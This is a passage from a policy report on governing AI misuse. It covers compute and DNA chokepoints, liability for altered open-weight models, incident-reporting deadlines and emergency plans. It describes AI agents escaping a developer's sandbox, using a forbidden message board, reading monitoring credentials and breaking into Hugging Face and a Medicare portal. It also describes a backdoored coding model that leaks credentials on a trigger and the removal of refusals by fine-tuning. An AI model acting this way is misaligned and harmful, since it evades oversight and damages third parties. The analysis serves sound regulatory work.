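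| DNA synthesis | Building a germ from its genetic sequence | DNA companies and makers of synthesis machines | Existing samples, suppliers that don't check, all other misuse |

### Chips

The chip chokepoint is tight only for large models. At one byte per parameter, Kimi K3 takes up 2,800 gigabytes. With chips that each have 192 gigabytes of memory, a user would need

2,800 ÷ 192 ≈ 14.6, or at least 15 chips,

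just to hold the model. An 8-billion-parameter model takes up 8 gigabytes and fits on a good gaming computer. Nobody could stop the misuse of small models by controlling chips without also controlling ordinary computers.

Chips matter more for whoever trains the next frontier model. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) accepts that American controls limit Chinese companies' computing power, but notes that they didn't stop DeepSeek from developing competitive open-weight models. Companies short of chips have a strong reason to find more efficient methods. Still, the leaked remarks of DeepSeek's chief executive showed that the shortage is real. Just Security concludes that export controls may gain time but can't determine who leads in AI when open-weight releases spread abilities worldwide. Defenders can use the extra time only if they know it is limited.

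### Cloud hosting

Someone without the 15 advanced chips needed to run Kimi K3 can rent them. At $5 per chip-hour, this would cost about $75 an hour, which would not deter a serious criminal. The International Center for Law & Economics' *You Can't Export-Control the Future* argues that debate focuses too much on chips and too little on the cloud services, identity systems and monitoring tools through which people use AI.

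A cloud company could check who its large customers are. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed making American providers verify the identity of foreign customers, but it had not finalised the rule when the Biden administration ended. Identity checks don't show what customers do with the chips they rent. To find out, the cloud company would have to inspect their programs and data, and many businesses rent private servers to avoid such inspection. The company would also find it as hard as Anthropic does to tell a customer who runs an altered model for fraud from one who runs it for security research.

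Private hardware is a bigger gap in these controls. Anthropic found that a consultant in Mali had used Claude to help build the state intelligence service a surveillance platform covering about 25 million SIM cards. Anthropic banned the account, but the finished platform ran on local computers with local models, so the ban didn't affect it, and a cloud company's checks wouldn't have either.

### Model distribution

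Governments could require platforms that distribute models to confirm that a powerful model has passed a safety review before listing it, much as the draft drug precursor rules would require online marketplaces to check sellers first. The requirement for models would mainly reduce casual misuse.

The American debate has concerned models' country of origin as well as their danger. Lawfare has reported talk of making companies liable for hosting Chinese models, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said that sanctions are "on the table". Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations signed a letter warning against broad restrictions on open models. Platforms could easily apply a test based on country of origin, but it would block safe Chinese models and allow dangerous American ones.

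A platform rule, like a ban, would have to apply before anyone downloads the file, and even then a platform in another country could offer it.

### DNA synthesis

A person who wants to build a virus but has no sample of it usually needs synthetic DNA, which specialised companies make to order. The companies can compare each order with the sequences of known dangerous germs and ask who the customer is. The first check works like a list of controlled chemicals, and the second like the questions for business buyers under the precursor rules. Both checks are useful whether the customer consulted a hosted AI model, a stolen one or an altered open-weight one, because the customer still has to obtain the DNA.

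Many leading DNA companies screen orders voluntarily. A US framework issued in 2024 made screening a condition for suppliers of federally funded research, but a May 2025 executive order told officials to revise or replace it. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed legal duties for sellers as part of a Biotech Act. As with precursors, when screening is voluntary, a company that refuses an order protects nobody if the customer can buy from a competitor that doesn't check.

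Screening can also miss dangerous orders. Microsoft researchers reported in 2025 that AI-designed variants of dangerous proteins could get past screening software, and that updates closed most of the gap, but not all. Some laboratories own machines that make DNA, so the duty to screen has to cover the makers of those machines too. People who already have samples may not need to order DNA. Anthropic thought the group behind the bird flu research probably had physical samples, in which case DNA screening might not have affected its work.

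False alarms are a problem for DNA screening too, because vaccine researchers order some of the same sequences as an attacker would, and every check delays them. An order can also reveal a company's unpublished product, so screeners need strict rules on who can see orders. But a DNA company handles far fewer orders than a chatbot has conversations, and each order is for something specific, so a person can review the doubtful ones. There is no comparable supplier to screen hackers, because an attacker with a capable model may need only a computer and an internet connection.

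## Who holds the duties once others modify, host or use a model

A chemical site has one operator, so an inspector or an injured neighbour knows whom to hold responsible. But an open-weight model can involve many parties. One company trains it, a stranger fine-tunes it, a website hosts the file, another company builds a product on it, and customers use the product.

The law usually gives each party that makes, modifies, hosts or uses a product duties for the part it controls. It also moves the maker's duties to anyone who changes a product so much that it becomes a new one. A garage that rebuilds a car's brakes becomes responsible for the brakes, while the carmaker stays responsible for the airbags. This threshold is harder to set for an AI model, because very little work can remove all its refusals.

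### When a modifier becomes the provider

The EU AI Act places most duties for a general-purpose model on its provider, the person or firm that develops the model (or has it developed) and supplies it in the EU under its own name. The Act doesn't specify when someone who modifies another company's model becomes a provider. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), this happens only if the change makes a significant difference to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicator is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing that went into the original training.

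Take a model with 400 billion parameters whose developer trained it on 15 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb, this took

6 × 400 billion × 15 trillion = 3.6 × 10^25 operations.

The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, so the presumption applies to this model. Someone who modifies the model would become its provider by using more than 1.2 × 10^25 operations, which means training it on another 5 trillion tokens.

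Now suppose that someone removes the model's refusals by fine-tuning it on 9,000 harmful questions and answers, three times over, as Zloczower and colleagues did with much smaller models. At 500 tokens per example, that is 13.5 million tokens, and the computing comes to

6 × 400 billion × 13.5 million ≈ 3.2 × 10^19 operations,

or about one 370,000th of the threshold.

A modifier that can't find out or estimate how much computing the original model took uses a fixed figure instead. This is a third of 10^25 operations if the original poses systemic risk and a third of 10^23 if it doesn't. In the example, the fixed figure is lower than the true threshold but still about 100,000 times what the modifier used.

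A modifier that crosses the threshold has to document only its own changes and training data. If the original model poses systemic risk, the modifier must also notify the Commission, and assess and reduce the risks of the new version. Few modifiers currently cross the threshold. The Commission presents the high threshold in its *General FAQ* as a way to let most developers build on existing models without a heavy regulatory burden.

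The Commission justifies the threshold partly by arguing that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the systemic risk. This suggests that the original provider should foresee smaller changes, including the cheap removal of refusals, and plan for them before release.

The amount of compute a modifier uses is a reasonable guide to how many new abilities it has added, but a poor guide to how many safeguards it has removed. But the guidelines aren't binding, and the underlying test includes a significant change in systemic risk, so the Commission or a court could decide that a modification that used little compute meets the test.

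Under the guidelines, if a customer fine-tunes a model through the developer's own service, control of the weights may be an important factor in deciding who modified it, which points to the developer. They also treat a company as the model's provider if the developer has clearly ruled out use of the model in the EU and the company builds it into a product and sells that product there.

### The open-source exemptions

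The AI Act exempts providers of some open-source models from keeping technical documentation for the authorities, writing documentation for companies that build on the model, and appointing a representative in the EU if they are based elsewhere. These providers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

To qualify, the provider must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. The licence must let anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model without paying. A licence doesn't qualify if it permits only research or if, like Meta's Llama licences, it requires companies with many users to get separate permission. However, the Commission accepts proportionate restrictions on dangerous uses, and allows a provider to verify users for security reasons if it doesn't discriminate unfairly.

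None of the three exemptions applies to a model with systemic risk. The developer of the 400-billion-parameter model has the same duties whether or not it publishes the weights. It also can't avoid the classification by citing its safeguards, because the Commission treats those as a way to manage the risk rather than as proof that there is none.

### Changes that create a high-risk system

The AI Act has separate rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in recruitment, education and policing. These rules start to apply in December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the kind of system. A company can become the provider of a high-risk system by substantially modifying one, or by giving an ordinary system a high-risk purpose.

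*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from the Brussels think tank CERRE, gives three examples. A company that uses a general-purpose chatbot to build a tool for ranking job applicants becomes the provider of a high-risk system, even though it hasn't changed the model. The company's status is less clear if it gives all its staff a chatbot and the personnel department uses it to summarise applications. An agent raises a harder problem, because it might start doing high-risk work that nobody assigned to it.

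CERRE suggests that official guidance list which kinds of change could make a modification substantial, including changes to filters and other safeguards. The guidance would help if the owner of a recruitment tool switched off its bias check, but it would do little about someone who removes a model's refusals and publishes the result, because that person may have no particular purpose in mind and the high-risk list mostly covers ordinary institutions rather than weapons or hacking.

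### Liability for defective software

The AI Act sets out what companies must do before anyone is hurt. Injured people who want compensation need a different law, such as the EU's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), which covers products placed on the market after December 8, 2026. Claimants have to show that the product was defective and caused their injury, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

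The directive treats software as a product. According to its preamble, this includes AI systems, whether the software is stored on a device or runs on someone else's servers. Hosted models are therefore easier to bring under this directive than under the Cyber Resilience Act. The preamble excludes mere information and source code, so a developer that publishes only weights might argue that the weights aren't software.

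A manufacturer can normally escape liability by proving that a defect probably arose after the product went on the market. It loses this defence if the defect comes from software or a lack of safety updates, and that cause is within its control. A product remains within the manufacturer's control for as long as the manufacturer can supply updates.

Suppose a company sells a home assistant built on an open-weight model and learns a year later that a stranger can make it unlock the front door by sending it a message. The company could send out an update but doesn't, and a burglar uses the trick and injures the owner. The company can't defend itself by arguing that nobody knew the trick at the time of sale, because it could have fixed the assistant since. The burglar's crime doesn't reduce the company's liability to the owner either.

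A developer that publishes weights can supply a new version, so on a literal reading it keeps control of copies it can't reach. But under the preamble, a manufacturer isn't liable if the owner fails to install an update. So publishing a repaired version would probably protect the developer from a claim about missing updates, even if many people keep the old one.

Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then supplies it commercially becomes liable as a manufacturer. The relevant safety rules determine which modifications are substantial. If they set no threshold, a modification is substantial when it both increases the danger and changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's risk assessment didn't foresee. This test doesn't depend on the amount of computing used, so removing a model's refusals is more likely to count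 here than under the Commission's one-third guideline. But if the developer's risk assessment predicted that refusals would be removed, the change might not meet this definition.

The directive doesn't apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A company that builds such software into a product is liable for the software's defects, but the volunteers who wrote it aren't. It is less clear whether a large company acts commercially when it gives away a model to attract customers to its paid services.

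Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for death, injury, damage to property, or loss of data they don't use for work. Hugging Face couldn't have used it to recover its costs from the July attack, and someone who loses savings to AI-assisted fraud can't claim for the money alone.

The protection will also start unevenly. Each EU country has to write the directive into its own law by December 9, 2026, but by August only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Greece, Spain and three others had made no known progress. Models that developers first supplied before the deadline, such as Kimi K3, probably stay under the 1985 directive, which doesn't mention software.

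### Modified models and third-party misuse in American law

California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning by the developer. The 400-billion-parameter model would fall below this threshold. A developer whose model exceeds it must publish a transparency report when it releases a new model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. A large developer must also explain in its framework how it decides whether a modification is substantial.

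These duties concern the developer's own modifications. An outsider who fine-tunes a published model has no duties under California's SB 53 unless they also use an enormous amount of computing power. New York amended its RAISE Act in 2026 to follow SB 53 more closely, and the act also places its duties on large developers.

An injured American usually seeks compensation through a negligence claim rather than under either law, and must show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the harm. Following common practice isn't always enough to count as reasonable care. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 case in which a court found a tugboat's owner at fault for not having a working radio receiver. Most tugboats had none, but a radio cost little compared with the cargo that was lost. They argue that courts could similarly use voluntary AI safety standards as evidence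 of what is reasonable.

An American judge later put this reasoning into a formula, under which a defendant is careless if

cost of the precaution < reduction in the chance of harm × size of the harm.

Suppose a $5 million safeguard would cut the chance of a $2 billion harm by one percentage point. The expected saving is $20 million, so leaving the safeguard out is careless. But if anyone can remove it in ten minutes, it barely reduces the chance of deliberate misuse. The precautions worth arguing about in court are then those that others can't easily undo, such as filtering the training data or not publishing the weights.

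The harder part of a claim against a developer is that someone else committed the crime. That doesn't automatically excuse the developer. A hotel that leaves a broken lock on a guest's door can be liable for a burglary, because a working lock is meant to prevent one. But American courts have been reluctant to hold the maker of a useful product liable for what a distant criminal does with it.

In *Gaines-Tabb v. ICI Explosives* (1998), victims of the Oklahoma City bombing sued a maker of ammonium nitrate, the bombers' main ingredient. A federal appeals court dismissed the claim because it considered the bombers' crime the real cause. It reasoned partly that few people could make such a bomb because it was so difficult, and that the company therefore had no reason to expect the attack. An AI developer could make the same argument about an ordinary model, but it is weaker for a model whose main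 danger is that it makes a difficult attack easy, especially if the developer's own tests showed this before release.

The EU directive has a stricter rule on third parties, but that rule applies only after the claimant has proved a defect. Negligence claims in Europe still depend on national law, because the EU abandoned a proposed AI Liability Directive in early 2025.

### Hosts and companies that run open-weight models

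If a developer uploads its model to a repository such as Hugging Face, the European Commission considers the developer, not the repository, to be the provider. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a website that stores users' uploads generally isn't liable for illegal ones unless it knows about them and fails to act quickly. American law gives websites broad protection for what their users post, though how far this extends to model weights is uncertain. A model that doesn't refuse harmful requests usually isn't illegal in itself, so a host often has no legal duty to remove it.

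Hosts therefore mostly set their own rules. Hugging Face scans uploads for malicious code and lets uploaders decide who may download a model. It doesn't seem to take models down for having their refusals removed, since it lists thousands labelled "abliterated". In May 2025, under pressure from payment companies, the image-model sharing site Civitai banned models that imitate real people. Users then uploaded more than 5,000 of these models to Hugging Face, the news site 404 Media reported.

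The Product Liability Directive gives distributors one stronger duty. If an injured person can't find a liable company in the EU, a distributor has one month to identify one or name its own supplier. If it does neither, it is liable itself. The same rule covers some online marketplaces where consumers buy from traders, but probably not a site where people download free files.

Companies that run open-weight models also take on work that the developer of a hosted model would do for them. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* describes guidance on this work that Microsoft and NVIDIA published in October 2026. The two companies warn that fine-tuning, merging or compressing a model can weaken its safeguards without making it noticeably worse at its tasks. A company that tests only how well the model does its tasks could easily miss this weakening.

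Microsoft and NVIDIA advise companies to check where a model came from before testing how it behaves. The developer can attach a cryptographic signature so companies can confirm that their copy matches the original. If there is no signature, the company should record this as an unresolved risk. It should also add its own filters, access limits and human oversight, and watch for new variants and misuse techniques.

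Behavioural tests alone can miss deliberate tampering. Researchers at the security company ProjectDiscovery used a public dataset and a rented chip to hide a backdoor in one of Alibaba's open-weight models. When given a certain trigger while working as a coding agent, the altered model handed over the project's credentials. A signature check would catch an altered copy passed off as Alibaba's original, but it would not stop people from downloading an altered model because they want one without safeguards.

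The guidance is voluntary, but an American court could consider it in a negligence case as evidence of what careful companies do.

### Control or the choice to release

Dries Buytaert, who founded the open-source web software Drupal, argues in *Responsibility follows control* on dri.es that developers should be responsible for training, testing and the decision to release. Repositories should be responsible for showing where files came from and keeping them intact. Companies that build products should be responsible for what an agent may access and when a person must approve its actions, and users should be responsible for deliberate misuse.

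He compares this to the rules on drunk driving, which apply to each party that could still have prevented an accident. Carmakers have to meet safety standards, drivers need a licence and must stay below an alcohol limit, and in many American states a bar can be liable for serving someone visibly drunk.

The opposing view is that a developer who publishes weights permanently gives up control for everybody and should be responsible for what follows. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei stresses this loss of control. He denies wanting a ban on open-weight models and calls those without dangerous capabilities a public good. Nvidia correctly replied that misuse isn't unique to open models, but the developer of a hosted model can still respond to misuse after it starts.

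Irreversibility is a strong reason to hold the developer responsible, because the developer makes the last decision that affects every copy. If the law considered only who had control at the time of the harm, it would reward the riskier choice, because a developer could reduce its responsibility by giving up control.

Making developers pay for all later harm can also prevent useful releases, because developers don't receive most of the benefits of a free model. Suppose a release would earn the developer $20 million, be worth $500 million to users and cause $100 million of expected harm. A developer that had to pay for all the harm would lose $80 million and keep the model private, although the release would do $420 million more good than harm. A developer that paid for none of it would publish the model even if the expected harm were $1 billion. Large companies could also bear the liability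 more easily than universities or small firms. In an industry letter on Microsoft's website, supporters of open weights warn that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure.

Buytaert accepts that release may be the last moment of meaningful control. He would let a government block a release if clear evidence showed that the release would make catastrophic harm much easier and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. As of July 2026, he had seen no public evidence that an open-weight model had met this standard. Both sides therefore agree that the developer is responsible for the decision to release, but they disagree, mainly about how much later harm that responsibility should cover.

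### A safeguard removed by an anonymous modifier

Suppose the modifier who used 3.2 × 10^19 operations uploads the altered 400-billion-parameter model under a false name for anyone to download for free. A stranger downloads it and uses it to write a program that shuts down a hospital's equipment, and a patient is injured.

| Party | EU AI Act | Product Liability Directive | American negligence law |
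|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Had to assess and reduce systemic risks | Liable if it supplied the original commercially and the original was defective | Liable if the release was careless and the crime was foreseeable |
| Modifier | Probably not a provider | Probably not liable, because the upload wasn't commercial | Possibly liable, if anyone can find them |
| Repository | Not the provider | Probably not liable | Probably protected |
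| Attacker | No duties as a provider | Not liable | Liable, and guilty of a crime |

If responsibility depends only on control, the attacker is most to blame, followed by the modifier. The patient may be unable to find either of them, and they may have no money. The repository can only delete its own copy. No company built a product on the altered model, so the party that Buytaert relies on to set permissions doesn't exist.

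The developer is the only party that the patient can both find and sue. It also can't plausibly claim to be surprised that someone altered its model, because thousands of altered models were already public. Making the developer pay would compensate the patient, but would be hard to justify if the developer had tested a version without refusals and found that it added little to what attackers could already do. The case for liability is much stronger if the developer skipped that test or released the model despite a bad result. This standard applies the control principle to the decision to release, and gives developers a reason to do worst-case testing like OpenAI's for gpt-oss.

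Liability wouldn't be enough for the largest harms, because no developer could pay for them. Kierans and colleagues point out that American law caps liability for nuclear accidents at the insurance available to the industry, and that the cap doesn't limit the damage itself. For a model that could contribute to a catastrophe, a duty to test before release matters more than a right to sue afterwards.

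Regulators could try to impose duties on the modifier instead. Lowering the computing threshold by a factor of 370,000 would cover almost everyone who fine-tunes a model, including hospitals and students, but the person with the false name would still ignore the rules. A rule against publishing versions with certain safeguards removed would be better targeted, but it would need an exception for security research.

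Lawmakers could also extend the directive's one-month rule to model repositories, which would require a repository to identify whoever uploaded a dangerous altered model or be held responsible for it. Repositories would then have a reason to check uploaders' identities. Like other controls on platforms, this would mainly discourage casual uploads, and it would burden researchers who have good reasons to stay anonymous.

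## Emergency plans for harm that happens elsewhere

An emergency plan is for the hours when people can still limit the harm, whereas a court might compensate the hospital patient years after the attack. Seveso III makes the operator of a chemical site responsible for planning inside the fence and a public authority responsible for planning outside it. An AI model can do harm in a country where its developer has no staff, on computers the developer doesn't know about, so most of the planning has to be for harm outside the developer's own sites.

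### Who could carry out each step

An emergency plan for a chlorine leak has roughly seven parts:

1. A trigger, such as a gas reading above a set level, defines what counts as an emergency.
2. An alarm alerts the control room and the fire service.
3. One person takes command.
4. Staff and firefighters take protective action, such as closing valves or evacuating streets.
5. The authority warns the public.
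6. Everyone involved practises beforehand in drills.
7. The commander declares a stand-down once the readings are back to normal.

An AI emergency needs the same steps, but who can carry them out depends on who holds the model.

| Step | Misused hosted model | Stolen model | Open-weight model | Agent on outside systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Developer's logs, or a victim | Developer, if it notices the theft | Victims and researchers | Developer's monitors, or the victim |
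| Alarm | Developer | Developer or police | Anyone who recognises the model | Whoever notices first |
| Command | Developer for its servers, authorities for the harm | Authorities | Authorities | Developer for the agent, victim for its own systems |
| Protective action | Developer blocks users, targets defend themselves | Mostly the targets | Mostly the targets | Developer stops the agent, victim isolates its systems |
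| Public warning | Authorities, with the developer's information | Authorities, with the developer's information | Authorities | Authorities, developer and victim |
| Drill | Developer and authorities | Developer, police and likely targets | Authorities and likely targets | Developer, authorities and likely targets |
| Stand-down | Developer and authorities | Nobody can be sure | Nobody can be sure | Developer and victim together |

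Command is hard to assign even when the developer still holds the model. One fire chief can direct everybody at a chemical fire, but in July neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face could give the other orders. They learned they were investigating the same incident only when OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke stolen credentials, as the programmer Simon Willison describes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*.

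A shared emergency line could make that conversation happen sooner. The victim would describe the attack once, and every developer would search its own logs for a match. California's SB 53 already makes developers publish a way for people to reach them, and New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to name three contacts for officials. Neither helps a victim who can't tell whose model is attacking. A shared line would be much less useful against a stolen or open-weight model, because no developer would have logs of the attack.

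It is also difficult to decide when to end an emergency response, because a copied model can be run indefinitely, unlike a chlorine release, which ends when the tank is empty. Under the EU's Code of Practice, as reproduced in the EU AI Act website's *AI Act Documents*, an incident is resolved once the developer has taken measures to repair the harm, if possible, and to assess and reduce the systemic risk. A developer could meet that definition while thieves were still running its model. Standing down too early is a risk even when the agents are on a developer's own machines. OpenAI found another version of the model family behind the Hugging Face attack six days after it thought it had shut down every version.

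### What counts as a reportable incident

The closest thing to a trigger in AI law is the definition of an incident that developers must report. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, reproduces California's definition. A "critical safety incident" is any of the following:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or copies them out, and this results in death or bodily injury.
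2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Tests designed to bring out this behaviour don't count.

The threshold for a catastrophic risk is the same as in the FRONTIER Act, which is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evaded the control of its developer or user.

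Under this definition, if a foreign intelligence service stole the weights of a developer's best model, the developer would not have to report the theft until it led to a death or an injury. The report would then come too late to prevent that harm.

New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same four-part definition. The version that New York's governor signed in December 2025 had a broader one. According to Mondaq, it covered events suggesting that a model could cause critical harm, such as unauthorised access to its weights or the model acting autonomously without a user's request. An amendment signed on March 27, 2026 replaced that definition, as the law firm Wiley explains in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

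The European definition is broader in some ways. Under the EU AI Act's *Article 3*, a serious incident is one in which an AI system directly or indirectly causes any of these:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The Code of Practice adds serious cybersecurity breaches, including theft of model weights, to its reporting timetable. But it also gives priority to the Act's definitions, so it is unclear whether a developer must report a break-in that does little damage. Draft guidance on serious incidents from the European Commission (2025) covers high-risk AI systems but not general-purpose models.

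| Law or code | Applies from | Usual deadline | Urgent deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | January 1, 2026 | 15 days after discovery | 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority if urgent |
| RAISE Act (New York) | January 1, 2027 | 72 hours after determining, or having reason to believe, that an incident occurred | Same as California | An office in the Department of Financial Services, or a suitable authority if urgent |
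| Code of Practice (EU) | August 2, 2025, for the legal duty behind it | 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |

In all three, the start of the deadline depends on what the developer knows. The EU deadlines start when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved. The wording of New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) makes it harder for a developer to delay reporting by keeping its investigation open. A large developer that fails to report in New York faces a penalty of up to $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each later one.

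Illinois has passed a similar law, whose reporting duties begin on January 1, 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The deadlines match New York's, but reports go to Illinois's emergency management agency and attorney general, as Illinois Senate Democrats announced. New York's original version would also have sent reports to an emergency agency, but the amended version sends them to a department that mainly regulates banks and insurers and is less likely to have staff ready to respond at night.

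California's 24-hour rule seems weaker than Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, where they write that it enables a rapid emergency response. The rule applies only when a "critical safety incident" poses an imminent danger, and three of the four kinds of incident require that someone has already suffered harm. If a developer learned that a customer was about to release a pathogen, it might have no duty under SB 53 to alert anyone.

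Even the shorter deadlines are too long for these reports to serve as an alarm. OpenAI's agents gained administrator control across several of Hugging Face's groups of machines in under 13 hours, according to Willison, while New York allows 72 hours for a report and California allows 15 days. The reports are more useful for the investigation afterwards. The EU Code asks for an update at least every four weeks until an incident is resolved, and for a final report analyzing its causes within 60 days after that.

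### The deadlines applied to Hugging Face and Medicare

SB 53 was in force when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, but the attack does not clearly meet the law's definition of an incident. It caused no reported deaths or injuries, and the known damage was far below $1 billion, so it could qualify only if the agents deceived OpenAI.

The agents got past OpenAI's barriers, communicated on a message board they were not supposed to have, and read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's systems. Axios reported that these included credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. A regulator could argue that the agents subverted the developer's controls and that an unsupervised cyberattack demonstrates catastrophic risk. OpenAI could reply that breaking through a barrier does not amount to deception and that reading a monitor's credentials does not disable it. The exception for tests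 probably would not help OpenAI, because the test was meant to measure hacking, not deception of the company.

The public may never find out whether OpenAI filed a report. California exempts incident reports from its public records law, and from 2027 its emergency office will publish only anonymised, combined information about them each year.

The European duty to report incidents was also in force. It has applied since August 2025, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. Cyberattacks are on the Code's five-day list. But the AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research before they go on the market, and an internal research model carried out most of the attack. CyberScoop reported that GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, so the duty might apply through that model if it was already on the EU market. In either case,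 a signatory has reason to report, because the Code covers incidents throughout a model's life.

Hugging Face had discovered the attack by July 13, but its discovery would not have started OpenAI's reporting period under any of these rules. Members of the public can report incidents to the California office, so Hugging Face could have reported the attack before OpenAI knew about it, although it could not have named the developer.

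Fortune (2026) dates the start of the attack to July 9, two days before the compromise described in OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, but this does not change the deadlines.

The table assumes that both break-ins were reportable and that all three sets of rules applied, although New York's law was not yet in force. The dates for Hugging Face depend on when OpenAI knew enough.

| When the clock starts | New York | EU Code | California |
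|---|---|---|---|
| July 5: OpenAI takes a compromised internal service offline | July 8 | July 10 | July 20 |
| July 16: Hugging Face announces an attack by unknown agents | July 19 | July 21 | July 31 |
| July 20: OpenAI links its agents to the attack | July 23 | July 25 | August 4 |
| August 12: OpenAI has logged the Medicare break-in | August 15 | August 17 | August 27 |

The deadlines for reporting the attack on Hugging Face most naturally run from July 20. OpenAI told Hugging Face that day and the public on July 21, before any of the deadlines, although a public statement is not a report to a regulator.

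A strict regulator might choose July 16 instead. OpenAI already knew that its agents had reached the internet during tests, and now a company had announced an attack by agents. Whether those facts amounted to a "reasonable belief" would depend partly on whether anyone at OpenAI had connected them.

The reporting period could start on July 5 only if the agents' escape was itself the incident, which is doubtful under the present definitions. Of these dates, only July 5 could have led to a report before the main compromise began on July 11. New York's deadline would have fallen three days before the compromise began, and California's nine days after. Defining incidents to include serious sandbox escapes would therefore do more to prevent harm than shortening the deadline for reporting the consequences.

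The Medicare break-in is easier to classify. The portal held aggregate statistics, nobody suffered physical harm, and there is no evidence that the agent deceived OpenAI. The break-in would not have met California's or New York's definition, and it probably did too little damage to count as a serious incident in Europe. OpenAI therefore probably broke none of these rules, even though it sent its email on September 10, two weeks after the latest deadline in the table.

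A timely report might not have reached Medicare anyway. California's authorities may forward reports to the governor, the legislature, the federal government and state agencies, but the list does not include foreign governments. New York's office may share the reports it receives with other government bodies at its discretion. None of these reporting rules expressly requires the developer to tell the organisation whose computers its agent broke into, even though that organisation is usually the one that can change the passwords.

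Medicare's case was arguably a near miss, which the EU Code defines as a situation where a serious incident could have happened but did not. The Code calls for data on near misses only as background to a report on a serious incident. A separate, less formal duty to notify the victim would cover cases like Medicare's without treating each one as a catastrophe.

### Plans for losing control of a model

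Loss of control means people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model. Zhang and colleagues describe how China has begun to include such events in its emergency planning. In February 2025, China's National Emergency Response Plan listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases as areas for "mass monitoring and prevention". That April, President Xi Jinping called for early warning and emergency response systems for AI.

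More detail came in September 2025 from TC260, a Chinese committee that writes cybersecurity standards. Its guidelines for companies that offer generative AI sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity. The response follows the same four phases that China uses for natural disasters and epidemics:

1. prevention and preparedness
2. monitoring and early warning
3. response and rescue
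4. recovery and reconstruction

The guidelines recommend automatic monitoring of a model's inputs and outputs, and they cover AI-generated cyberattacks and tampering with models. But Zhang and colleagues judge that China's current measures mainly address harmful content and security problems rather than catastrophes.

The paper proposes making frontier safety frameworks compulsory in China and requiring tests for catastrophic risk. China already has a voluntary precedent. In July 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory and the social enterprise Concordia AI proposed "yellow lines" that call for more protection and "red lines" that can stop further development or release.

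Frameworks of this kind fit the first two phases well but offer little for the last two. Zhang and colleagues partly acknowledge this when they compare their interest to fire-resistant building codes rather than fire escapes. Prevention is better, but an AI model can still leave its developer's control. If a copy is already running on someone else's computers, a threshold in the original developer's framework does not help anyone decide what to disconnect.

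Signatories of the EU Code estimate when they might develop a model that exceeds the highest risk tier their existing models have reached, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that authorities could use these estimates to prepare. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) reports that the United States still had no comprehensive federal AI law in August 2026. California's SB 53 requires the state's emergency office to collect and review incident reports, but not to write a response plan for AI.

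Any such plan would have only a few broad options. If the model runs on its developer's servers, the developer can shut off access to it or stop it. If it runs on rented machines, the cloud company can disconnect them once someone identifies them. Organisations under attack can isolate their networks and replace stolen credentials. A warning can at least help everyone else protect themselves.

These options have drawbacks, so someone should decide on them beforehand. A hospital that cuts its network connection keeps the attacker out but may also lose access to test results from an outside laboratory. A cloud company that can't tell which of 1,000 machines a model is using has to choose between disconnecting 999 uninvolved customers and letting the model run. The plan should specify who may order a disconnection, what evidence they need and how an affected customer gets service back.

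Drills would test whether the plan works. Seveso III requires operators and authorities to test emergency plans at least every three years. That interval is too long for AI, since models and staff can change completely in that time.

A useful drill could give a company evidence of an unknown agent on its servers, as Hugging Face had in July, and measure how long the agent's developer took to recognise and stop it. Hugging Face cut off the attackers on July 13, and OpenAI linked the attack to its own agent seven days later, on July 20. OpenAI now aims to respond within an hour of its monitors detecting a problem. A drill would show whether it could respond as quickly to a warning from outside the company.

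The organisers could then repeat the drill with an open-weight model, which no developer could switch off. Participants would have to practise isolating systems and warning other targets without relying on a shutdown.

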